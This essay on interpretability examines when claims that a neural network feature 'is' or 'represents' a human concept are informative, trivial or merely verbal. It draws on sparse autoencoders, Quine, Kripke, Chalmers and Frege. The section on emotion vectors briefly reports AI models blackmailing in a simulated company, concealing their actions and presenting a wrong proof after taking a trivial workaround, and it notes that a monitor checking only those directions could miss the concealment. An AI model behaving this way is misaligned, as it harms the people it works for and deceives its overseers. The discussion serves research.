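# Informative and trivial claims that a neural network feature matches a human concept

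## Features, concepts and the claims that link them

A feature claim is a statement that some unit inside an artificial neural network is, represents or corresponds to a concept that people use. Examples are "this direction is the concept of deception" and "this neuron detects curves". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often make such claims. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, so someone must then connect those numbers to words. Some of these connections are discoveries, while others would hold whatever the network was like, and some disputes about them are only about the meaning of a word. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the numbers are, what a concept is, and what a verb such as "is" or "represents" means in the claim.

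### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called the layer's activation for that input. A language model, which predicts text, produces one activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. A neuron is one position in the list and corresponds to one axis of that space. A direction is any arrow through the space, whether or not it lies along an axis. The dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly an activation $h$ points along a direction $\phi$, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results.

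*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, explains that the axes matter to the computation in the parts of a network that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a modern language model adds its output, has no special axes.

Early researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one thing. Some neurons do, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to people. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores many more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Overlapping features interfere a little when they are active together, but the interference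 stays low if few features are active at once. Each neuron's axis then overlaps with many feature directions, so the neuron responds to all of those features. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Superposition also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is roughly a sum of meaningful vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives each concept $c$ its own vector $e(c)$ and writes the activation as $\sum_i e(c_i)$ over the concepts present. Barez and colleagues write $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of direction $\phi_i$ on the given input. Unlike the first formula, this one, taken alone, contains only vectors and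 numbers, not concepts. Known exceptions to the hypothesis include features that need several dimensions or interact nonlinearly, and the review regards it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of directions, one would like to recover the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Leaving out some constant terms, it computes

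$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$, with one number for each latent, or unit of the dictionary. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second step adds up the dictionary vectors $d_i$, each weighted by its latent, to give the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The dictionary usually has several times as many vectors as $h$ has dimensions. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the $d_i$ to make this loss small, on average over a great many activations:

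$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Designers also fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the intuition behind all these designs, which is that a whole body of text may span a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains few.

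A small example shows the loss at work. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has four vectors:

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1, 0), \quad d_3 = (0, 0, 1), \quad d_4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0).$$

The activation is $h = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5)$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. One exact reconstruction is $1.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2 + 0.5\,d_3$, with a penalty of $0.1 \times 3.3 = 0.33$. Another exact reconstruction, $2\,d_4 + 0.5\,d_3$, has a penalty of $0.25$, so training favours it. Dropping $d_3$ as well would reduce the penalty to $0.2$ but leave an error of $0.25$, for a total loss of $0.45$. The lowest loss, $0.245$, comes from a slightly inexact reconstruction with latent 4 at $1.95$ and latent 3 at $0.45$. The penalty makes every reading slightly too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

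Suppose latent 1 is active on dates, latent 2 on recipes and latent 4 on bridges. The first neuron's value is $1.2$ on this activation because of a bridge, but it could also be $1.2$ on a text with a date and no bridge. This makes the neuron polysemantic. The encoder has to learn to keep latent 1 at zero when the signal on its axis comes from $d_4$.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and nothing in the equations refers to concepts such as dates, recipes or bridges. The labels come later, usually from a person or a language model that looks over the texts on which a latent is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many different sparse dictionaries can reach similar values of the loss, so a low loss does not show that the latents match any particular set of concepts.

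### Two things called a feature

Researchers have used "feature" both for a unit inside the network and for the thing outside the network that the unit responds to. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples of this in a post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a 2020 paper on image models, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", referring to units in the network, but they also described neurons recognising "dog related features, including heads", referring to parts of the dog.

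Williams's remedy is a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is whatever inside the system does the representing, and its content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. For the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" that Anthropic researchers found in one of their models, the vehicle is a direction in activation space and the content, if the label is right, is the bridge. Using "feature" only for the vehicle removes the confusion and has no drawback. A commenter under the post thought it more dangerous to confuse features found by their statistics at one place in the network with features found by their effect on the whole computation. The standard SAE finds the first kind, because its loss contains no term for what the rest of the network does with a latent.

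Questions about content are separate from questions about vehicles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both, such as whether language models represent facts about real things or only the distribution of words (content), and whether they use single neurons or oblique directions (vehicles). A researcher could be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content. A harder problem is what determines a vehicle's content, so that it represents cats and not dogs, or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have proposed the inputs that activate the vehicle, the behaviour it drives, its relations to other vehicles, and a structural similarity between the vehicles and the world. Two people who hold different theories could assign different contents to one latent while agreeing on every measurement. Even the kind of content may be unclear,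 since a latent labelled "Paris" might represent the city or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

Definitions of "feature" also differ in whether they require a feature to match a concept. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the space of activations, and treat whether it means anything as a separate, empirical question. Peng and colleagues call any single dimension a feature, and reserve "interpretable feature" for one whose values follow the presence or absence of a single concept. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This makes "this feature corresponds to a concept" true by definition, and the claim that could be false is that a given structure is a feature at all.

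### What "concept" can mean

The logician Gottlob Frege complained in 1892 that people use "concept" sometimes in a psychological sense, sometimes in a logical one, and sometimes in a confused mixture of both. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) opens with this remark, which also applies well to interpretability.

In much of the technical work, a concept is in practice a string of words. Peng and colleagues explicitly treat concepts as descriptions in natural language. A claim that a feature matches a concept then means that the description predicts when the feature is active. A concept can also be treated as a set of cases, so that the concept of a bridge is the set of all bridges. The claim then means that the feature is active on exactly those cases, and two descriptions that cover the same cases count as one concept.

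*Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence's (2023) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three main views of what concepts are: mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the senses that Frege assigned to words. The standard view in cognitive science is now that they are mental representations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The choice affects what it can mean for a feature to match a concept. If a concept is a mental representation, it is a physical thing in somebody's head, so a latent cannot be that concept, though it might be a counterpart with the same content. If the concept of a bridge is an ability, say to tell bridges from other things and draw conclusions about them, it seems to belong to a whole system, and a single latent could at most contribute to it. If a concept is an abstract meaning, a latent can express it, as the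 English word "bridge" does, without being it.

In their review, Barez and colleagues use "concept" in another sense, to mean a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that is recognisable across contexts and need not have any natural human description. This sense is useful because a network may well sort its inputs in ways for which nobody has a word. But it is so broad that almost any latent that is active on some recurring pattern qualifies. Claiming that the latent matches a human concept means also claiming that people already have the category and can apply it to new cases without consulting the network.

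### What the verbs commit a speaker to

The verb carries a good part of the claim. Five are common, and in ordinary use they ask for quite different things.

| Verb | What the speaker is committed to | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| corresponds to | On some body of data, the feature's readings go with the concept | No association on that data |
| detects | The reading is high where the concept applies and low where it does not | Too many misses or false alarms |
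| causes | Changing the feature changes the output in a way that fits the concept | The output stays as it was, or changes in some unrelated way |
| represents | The feature carries information about the concept, and on stronger readings the network uses it | Depends on the reading |
| is | The feature and the concept, or the feature and the network's representation of it, are one and the same | Any difference between the two |

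Correspondence relates a feature, a concept and a dataset, so a claim that a feature corresponds to a concept is incomplete unless it specifies the data. Joshi and colleagues imagine a feature that separates honest sentences from dishonest ones, on data where the honest sentences are also the formal ones. These data support "honesty" and "formality" equally well, and only new examples that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest, can decide between them.

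"Represents" is the most ambiguous of the five. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found three senses of the word, from weak to strong, across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. In the weakest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stronger sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or stored in a form the system could use, and the strongest requires the system to actually use it.

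Only the two stronger usages allow a representation to be wrong. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that a face-sensitive region of the brain responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. On the weakest usage, that region represents "face or face-like object", so its response to an outlet is not an error. To say that the region misrepresented an outlet as a face, one needs a task, such as recognising other people, or some knowledge of what the rest of the brain does with the signal. Someone defending a label on a latent can likewise widen the claimed content to cover every awkward case, but then no case can count against the claim.

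Even under the strongest usage, proof that a system uses a state does not settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and drives the animal to snap at prey, but there is still debate over what exactly its activity represents.

To measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports, Joshi and colleagues sorted the verbs in 186 claims from 50 papers by the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. They put "activates on" and "predicts" on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes" and "represents" on the third. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording was on a higher rung than the method could support. That figure is uncertain,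 because the language models that did the annotating agreed only moderately about how strong a given wording was, and because it falls to 47 per cent if one discounts phrases that may be mere convention. Joshi and colleagues also note that many researchers write "encodes" to mean only that the information can be decoded. In those cases the finding may be sound, and a critic who denies that the network "really" encodes the concept may be objecting only to the choice of word.

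Read literally, the claim that a feature "is" a concept is almost always false, since a direction in a space of activations is neither a thing, such as a bridge, nor a person's idea of it. Speakers usually mean that the feature "is the network's representation of" the concept, and "the" implies that there is no other, which is a strong claim. Researchers have found a single direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that the network may also represent refusal in other places and forms that nobody has yet found.

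The claim "latent 4 detects bridges", from the example above, would be in doubt if latent 4 stayed at zero throughout a page about the Forth Bridge or activated on a recipe for soup. It is hard to think of a text or an experiment that would count against the weaker claim "latent 4 corresponds to some concept" if concepts can include ones that no person has. The same evidence might support both claims. Before asking how good that evidence is, one has to ask what would have had to be different for each claim to be false.

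## When a feature claim is a definition, a discovery or a choice of words

In a hypothetical example, a researcher called Ines reads some texts that activate latent 4127 of a sparse autoencoder. They mention ships and quays, so she decides to call it the harbour feature. A week later, annotators who have never seen an activation read 2,000 other passages and mark those about harbours, and Ines compares their list with the passages on which the latent is active. Later still, she and a colleague, Tom, agree about every activation of the latent and everything that happens when someone changes it, but Ines holds that it represents harbours, and Tom that it merely detects harbour vocabulary.

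A published paper could describe any of these episodes with the sentence "latent 4127 is a harbour feature". That sentence is a definition in the notebook, reports a discovery after the annotators' work, and may be only a choice of words in the quarrel with Tom.

### Truth by definition

Immanuel Kant called a statement analytic if it attributes to its subject only what the concept of the subject already contains, as "bachelors are unmarried" does. A statement that adds something to the concept is synthetic. "Contains" is a metaphor, and W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, restated Kant's idea as truth "by virtue of meanings and independently of fact". He then argued that nobody had explained what it is for a statement to be true in this way.

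Quine argues that the usual explanations of analyticity are circular. "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic, "no unmarried man is married", when one replaces "bachelor" with its synonym, so analyticity rests on synonymy. Synonyms must do more than apply to the same things, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals and still differ in meaning. Dictionaries don't explain synonymy either, because a lexicographer only reports a synonymy that already exists. One could define synonyms as terms that can be swapped without turning a true sentence false, even in sentences containing the word "necessarily". But Quine thought that "necessarily" makes sense only to someone who already understands "analytic".

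Quine, the best-known critic of analytic truth, allowed one clear exception, for new expressions introduced purely as abbreviations. Such an expression means the same as the old one because its inventor created it for that purpose. Ines's notebook entry introduces an expression in this way, so even Quine could accept that "latent 4127 is the harbour feature" is true by definition on the day she writes it.

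The philosophers Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, replied that people who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree about where to apply them, even in new cases, and that this would be odd if the words marked no difference. Pigden, in *Two Dogmatists*, objects that members of a community can learn to draw the same line without any real difference behind it, for instance if one side is just a list of unrelated subcategories.

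Grice and Strawson also gave an example that helps with feature claims, whoever is right about this. If a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic, his listeners will not believe him, but they know that hearing the child explain the theory and answer questions about it would change their minds. If he says instead that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means this literally, they have no idea what to look for and start to wonder whether he knows what "adult" means.

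The same check works on latent 4127. If Tom claimed that it was inactive on every passage about harbours, Ines would doubt him, but she could imagine a printout that would prove him right. If he had read the notebook entry and still denied that latent 4127 was the harbour feature, she could only ask what he meant by "harbour feature". The check will not give a clear answer in some cases, but it does not require a general theory of meaning.

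A definition of this kind leaves open whether the latent behaves as its name suggests. "Harbour" is an ordinary English word, so readers take it as a description. When Ines writes "harbour feature" above a graph, they expect the latent to be active on an article about the port of Rotterdam, and they may be wrong. An arbitrary name would not create that expectation. *VASAE* (2026), which presents a way of attaching a vocabulary token to each dictionary direction during training, treats the resulting names as "a preliminary indexing tool" and leaves the explanation of behaviour to later analysis. This caution is reasonable because labels do fail. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous features whose automated labels fitted neither the texts that activated them nor the effects of steering with them.

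### Names that a description fixes

Ines could have introduced the name in another way. Suppose she had written, before running anything, "Let 'the harbour feature' name whichever latent has the highest activation on the Rotterdam article." She then runs the article through the network and finds that latent 4127 comes top. She can now assert two things:

- The harbour feature is the latent with the highest activation on the Rotterdam article.
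- The harbour feature is latent 4127.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* notes that philosophers have sometimes used "analytic", "necessary" and "a priori" (knowable without observation) interchangeably. Saul Kripke argued in his 1970 lectures, which became the book *Naming and Necessity*, that a truth can be necessary without being a priori, or a priori without being necessary. One of his examples is the metal bar in Paris that once served as the standard metre. Someone who defines "metre" as the length of that bar at a certain moment knows without measuring that the bar was one metre long then. But this truth is contingent, because the bar could have had another length at that moment if somebody had heated it. The opposite case is the truth that the morning star is the evening star, which had already puzzled Frege. Astronomers had to discover it, but on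 Kripke's view it is necessary, because both names refer to Venus, and Venus could not have been a different planet from itself.

Ines's first statement resembles the one about the metre. She knows it before she looks, provided that one latent does come top. It is still contingent, because the same latent might have stayed at zero on the article if someone had altered its encoder weights beforehand. Establishing her second statement required running the network. But if Kripke is right, that statement could not have been false, since both names refer to the same latent.

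"It could have been false" can therefore mean that the world could have been different, or that the check could have come out differently. Feature claims call for the second meaning, which takes into account how the speaker picked out the two sides. By that standard, the first statement is trivial, because it would have been true whichever latent had been selected. The second statement is only modestly informative, because Ines learns from it which number to look up but nothing yet about other texts on harbours.

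### What the annotators can discover

Suppose the annotators mark 100 of the 2,000 passages as about harbours, latent 4127 is active on 90, and 72 passages are in both groups. If the groups were unrelated, we would expect about $100 \times 90 / 2000 = 4.5$ passages in both. The claim that the latent corresponds to harbours on this body of text has therefore passed a test it could have failed. The test was fair because the annotators labelled the passages without seeing the activations. If they had looked at the activations first and adjusted their idea of a harbour to fit, they would have produced some of the agreement themselves.

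A stronger claim would be that latent 4127 *is* the network's representation of harbours. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) separates two uses of "is" that people tend to confuse in claims like this. The "is" of definition occurs in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", and the "is" of composition in "his table is an old packing case". One can add "and nothing else" to both sentences, though it would be nonsense after "her hat is red". The statement about squares is true by definition, but someone has to look at the table to find out whether it is a packing case, because the two terms have unconnected meanings even when they describe the same object.

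Place wanted to show that consciousness might be a process in the brain, and he treated this as a scientific hypothesis like "lightning is a motion of electric charges". His opponents ruled it out because people can describe their sensations without knowing anything about brains. He replied that two descriptions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. The same reply applies to the objection that a feature cannot be a representation of harbours if it is an entry in a dictionary of vectors, because "vector" and "representation" mean different things.

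But Place did not think that correlation was enough for identity. The tides follow the phases of the moon, but nobody takes a table of tides for a record of the moon's phases. According to Place, people accept that two sets of observations are of the same event when the scientific theory behind one set explains the other. For example, electric charges moving through the atmosphere produce the kind of visual stimulation that makes an observer report a flash. An overlap of 72 passages does not explain why the network writes sensibly about harbours, putting cranes on the quay and ships at their berths. Ines would have to show how the activity of latent 4127 leads to those sentences. Even then, as with the direction for refusal, she could not add "and nothing else".

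### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a dispute is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and the rest of their dispute arises wholly from that. The classic example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, always facing him. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel are, but whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

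Definitions are often hard to come by, so Chalmers offers a test that does without them, the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree about the facts, and which is part of the original dispute. Roughly, if they came to agree on this sentence, either way, they would, if reasonable, agree on the original one too.
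3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the facts. If there is none, it was verbal.

When two parties disagree about what some X is, a variant of this method helps. They label their definitions X₁ and X₂, then check whether they still disagree about anything involving either one.

If Tom and Ines can't use "represents" or "detects" in their quarrel over latent 4127, Tom might say that he expects it to be active on a crossword solution that lists "berth", "tug" and "quay", and inactive on a story, told in everyday words, about boats sheltering from a storm behind a sea wall. If Ines expects the reverse, they disagree about the network and could settle the matter with an afternoon's work. In the example, however, they agree on every activation, including these, and on every effect. Perhaps Ines uses "represents" in the strongest of Baker and colleagues' three senses,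 while Tom reserves the word for systems that have had some contact with real harbours. They can then end the quarrel by agreeing that latent 4127 represents harbours in Ines's sense but not in Tom's.

The dispute might survive if a representation's function depends on its history. Williams and colleagues define a representation partly by its function, which is to encode information and so drive appropriate behaviour. Some philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, tie a thing's function to its history. On their view, a heart's function is to pump blood because hearts persisted by pumping blood. Ines and Tom could then agree about everything the latent does today and still disagree about whether training kept it for tracking harbours or for tracking words. Copies of the network saved during training might contain evidence on that. So when two people agree on all present activations and effects,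 their dispute is likely, but not certain, to be verbal.

Chalmers adds an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", then banning it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement that might be real. He expects this to happen in English only with especially basic concepts. "Represents" is probably not one of them, though "conscious" might be. He also warns that a dispute can be verbal and still have serious consequences, as with whether an act counts as torture. The same would be true of a dispute over "deception" if a safety rule required a company to withdraw any model that had a deception feature.

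### Do emotion vectors deserve their name?

Psychological labels are a good place to try the test because they suggest so much. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported directions for 171 emotion words inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write stories about a character who feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics, without using the word or any direct synonym. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies. This left one "emotion vector" for each word.

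The vectors affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites a starker result from the same study. In a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. The Anthropic team concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

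The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross reject the term. For them, an emotion has to interpret situations flexibly and also reorganise processing, as fear does when it narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They think the study found "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts". Most of this disagreement is verbal, which becomes clear if the word "emotion" is banned except in the phrase "emotion concept", which both sides use. Both sides accept the steering results and agree that the model represents emotion concepts, and Sofroniew and colleagues themselves recommend reading their results that way. Neither side thinks the study found a lasting internal mood, since the vectors follow whatever is relevant to the next few words. The model has functional emotions₁, and nobody in the dispute claims to have shown that it has functional emotions₂.

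Part of the disagreement is still factual. Goldenberg and Gross state that the vectors do not narrow attention or speed up decisions, on the grounds that each pass through the network has a fixed structure. That argument is weak. The sequence of layers is fixed, but the network uses its activations to recalculate how much each token draws on each earlier one, and steering changes the activations. A model that reasons in writing can also vary how long it deliberates. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that when Anthropic steered a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, with emotion vectors, the amount of deliberation changed along with the rate of destructive actions. Researchers can investigate whether steering with "afraid" makes a model draw more heavily on the threatening words in its prompt without deciding what an emotion is.

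Peiris's own disagreement with the label is factual. She proposes that the network tracks situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that the emotion vectors pick up part of this because people describe situations in emotional language. She points out that steering with a vector for "perfectionist", a trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as steering with "paranoia". She also cites a task in which the model could not prove a theorem. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model tried and fell once it settled on a trivial workaround, and activation of the "satisfied" vector rose as it presented a wrong proof. The rise in "satisfied" is weaker evidence than she takes it to be, because people can also feel satisfied with a wrong proof.

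Two of the experiments she proposes would distinguish between the hypotheses. The first would measure the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had reported that sparse autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but had not reported the emotion vectors. If the vectors stayed flat, something important about the episodes would lie outside all 171 directions, and a monitor that checked only those directions would miss it. But a flat result would not show what the "desperate" vector tracks when it is active. The second experiment addresses that more directly by testing whether features associated with cheating on a task become active before "desperate" rises or only afterwards.

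Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well vocabulary alone can identify the emotion in a story. He used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, and averaged them over each of 709 stories about twelve emotions. Another model had written the stories under instructions not to name the emotion. For stories on new topics, the averages picked out the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for random guessing. A story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife describes a desperate situation, but it will also contain many words that often occur near "desperate". Success on such stories therefore does not show whether a feature represents the concept or detects the vocabulary.

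Other tests can separate them, as Barenholtz agrees. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user who feels great after taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, than at 1,000. The other words were cheerful and stayed the same, so a detector of frightening vocabulary should not have reacted. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the vectors in another model from 205,200 new stories. In documents containing a vector's own emotion word, the highest activation fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. This counts against the simplest lexical reading, that the vector detects a single word, but the vector may still respond to the vocabulary that usually surrounds that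 word. The vectors were also noisy, with at least 52 per cent of them peaking on tokens that express no concept.

### True by construction and still surprising

An old puzzle, the paradox of analysis, suggests that claims true by definition are not always easy to recognise. C. H. Langford put it to G. E. Moore in 1942. If the analysis "a brother is a male sibling" is correct, then "brother" and "male sibling" have the same meaning, and the analysis seems to convey no more than "a brother is a brother". If it conveys more, then the two expressions differ in meaning and the analysis is wrong. Every analysis would therefore have to be either trivial or false.

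Yet some analyses are both correct and instructive. Chalmers mentions the mathematical concept of a limit, where working out the definition was clearly substantive progress. A common response to the paradox of analysis is that someone can fully understand two expressions without noticing that they mean the same thing. The consequences of a definition can be even harder to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* suggests that Kant may have overlooked the difference between what a concept contains and what logic can derive from it because the logic he knew was so limited.

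In interpretability, the way researchers construct a direction can produce a result that looks like a finding. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) extracted a "pain direction" from 25 language models by subtracting the average activation on a pool of control sentences from the average activation on sentences about pain. The control pool included sentences about fear, so the subtraction itself could have made the pain direction less similar to the fear direction. The two directions did have a low cosine (a cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles), but this doesn't by itself show that the models distinguish pain from distress in general.

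An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the subtraction. Let $p$ and $f$ be the average vectors for pain and fear, measured from a neutral baseline, each with length 1 and with a cosine of $0.6$ between them. If half the controls are about fear and half are neutral, the pain direction is by definition $p - \tfrac{1}{2}f$, the pain vector minus half the fear vector. Its dot product with $f$ is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ and its length is $\sqrt{1 - 0.6 + 0.25} \approx 0.81$. Its cosine with fear is therefore only about $0.12$, compared with $0.6$ before the subtraction.

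Tagliabue and colleagues found the problem themselves and reported it in a second version of their paper. Barenholtz reports that when they used a neutral baseline for one of their sets of sentences, the cosine with fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58, and the cosine with negative emotion from 0.21 to 0.77. His static word vectors showed the same pattern. The original low values were largely a result of the researchers' formula rather than a discovery about the models, though they were not wholly trivial, because the subtraction made them likely without guaranteeing them.

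### Four sources of triviality

The simplest way to make a feature claim trivial is to let the feature define the label. Suppose latent 4127 is active on a passage about an airport, and Ines decides that an airport is a kind of harbour for aircraft. When it is active on a passage about a hotel lobby, she decides that the lobby is a harbour for travellers. If she continues, "harbour" comes to mean whatever activates latent 4127. She may never notice that she has gone back to the notebook entry, because each step looks like a small refinement of the label.

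A flexible enough mapping between the network and the concept has a similar effect. Suppose Ines gives up on single latents and looks for any weighted sum of a layer's 4,096 neurons that equals 1 on harbour passages and 0 on the others. With 1,000 passages, she has more weights than conditions, so some set of weights will satisfy every condition exactly, as long as none of the 1,000 activation vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Such weights would exist even if she had assigned the ones and zeros by tossing a coin. Theorists have proved a related result, that a match between a whole network and an algorithm always exists if the translation between them is permissive enough.

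Other claims are trivial because the test is too easy to pass. Ines might report that latent 4127 is active on 72 of the 100 harbour passages and propose a pass mark of 70. But a latent that was active on 1,900 of the 2,000 passages, for reasons unrelated to harbours, would be expected to score 95. Her 72 is impressive only because latent 4127 is active on few passages overall. Researchers compare their features with random ones partly to catch pass marks that are too easy to meet.

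Finally, the label may be so broad that almost any feature satisfies it. If "physical things and places" applies to 1,900 of the 2,000 passages, it will fit about 86 of 90 passages chosen at random. Ines's narrower label, "harbours", fits 72 of the 90 passages on which latent 4127 is active. She could probably raise her score by switching to the broad label, but she would lose nearly everything she had learned about the latent from the annotators' list.

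## Sense and reference applied to feature labels

Ines learned something from the annotators because they had found the harbour passages by reading, without using latent 4127, and still arrived at much the same set as the latent. Frege explained informative identity statements in a similar way.

### Frege's puzzle

"Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Anyone can accept "Hesperus is Hesperus" without looking at the sky, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was an astronomical discovery. This difference is hard to explain if a name contributes only the thing it stands for to a sentence. Both sentences would then relate Venus to itself, and nobody could learn more from one than from the other. Frege stated the puzzle in *On Sense and Reference* (1892) for true statements of the forms "a = a" and "a = b". One of his examples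 was the discovery that the same sun rises every morning.

Frege had earlier thought that "a = b" was about the names, meaning that the signs "a" and "b" stand for the same thing. He gave this up because people are free to use any sign for anything. The statement would then record only a decision about words, as Ines's notebook entry did, and astronomers could make that decision without observing anything.

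Frege's solution was to distinguish a name's reference, the object it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that object. "The evening star" presents Venus as a bright point in the west after sunset, and "the morning star" presents it as one in the east before dawn. An identity statement is true if the two names have the same reference, and it can be informative if their senses differ.

Senses also help with a puzzle about belief. Someone who has never heard of Venus may believe that Hesperus will be visible tonight without believing that Phosphorus will be. Frege held that after "believes that" a name refers to its usual sense, so one name cannot always replace the other there. Similarly, Ines may expect latent 4127 to be active on the Rotterdam article but have no expectation about the latent that makes the model write about tugboats, even if they are the same latent.

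### Routes to a feature and routes to a concept

A researcher can pick out a feature by its coordinates, its activating examples or its effects. "The latent at position 4127", "the latent with the highest activation on the Rotterdam article" and "the latent whose amplification fills the output with ships" might all refer to one latent. If they do, joining any two of these phrases with "is" makes a true identity statement of the kind Frege discussed.

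The latent that best detects harbours could easily be different from the one that best makes the model talk about harbours. In a standard sparse autoencoder, latent $i$ reads an activation through row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W$, but amplifying the latent pushes the activation along the dictionary vector $d_i$. The loss does not require these two vectors to point the same way, so it would be a discovery that the same latent is best at both.

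People can identify a concept by a word, by a rule such as "a sheltered stretch of water where ships load and unload", or by judging particular cases. A feature claim pairs one of these ways of identifying a concept with a way of identifying a feature, and it is informative to the extent that the two are independent. One way to check their independence is to suppose that latent 4127 had been active on recipes instead. The name "harbour feature", as the notebook defines it, would still have applied to the latent. The annotators would have marked the same 100 passages, but their list would no longer have matched the passages on which the latent was active.

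Independence can be partial. If Ines had collected the 2,000 passages by searching for texts that activated the latent, the annotators would still have read them independently of the latent, but the selection of passages would have depended on it.

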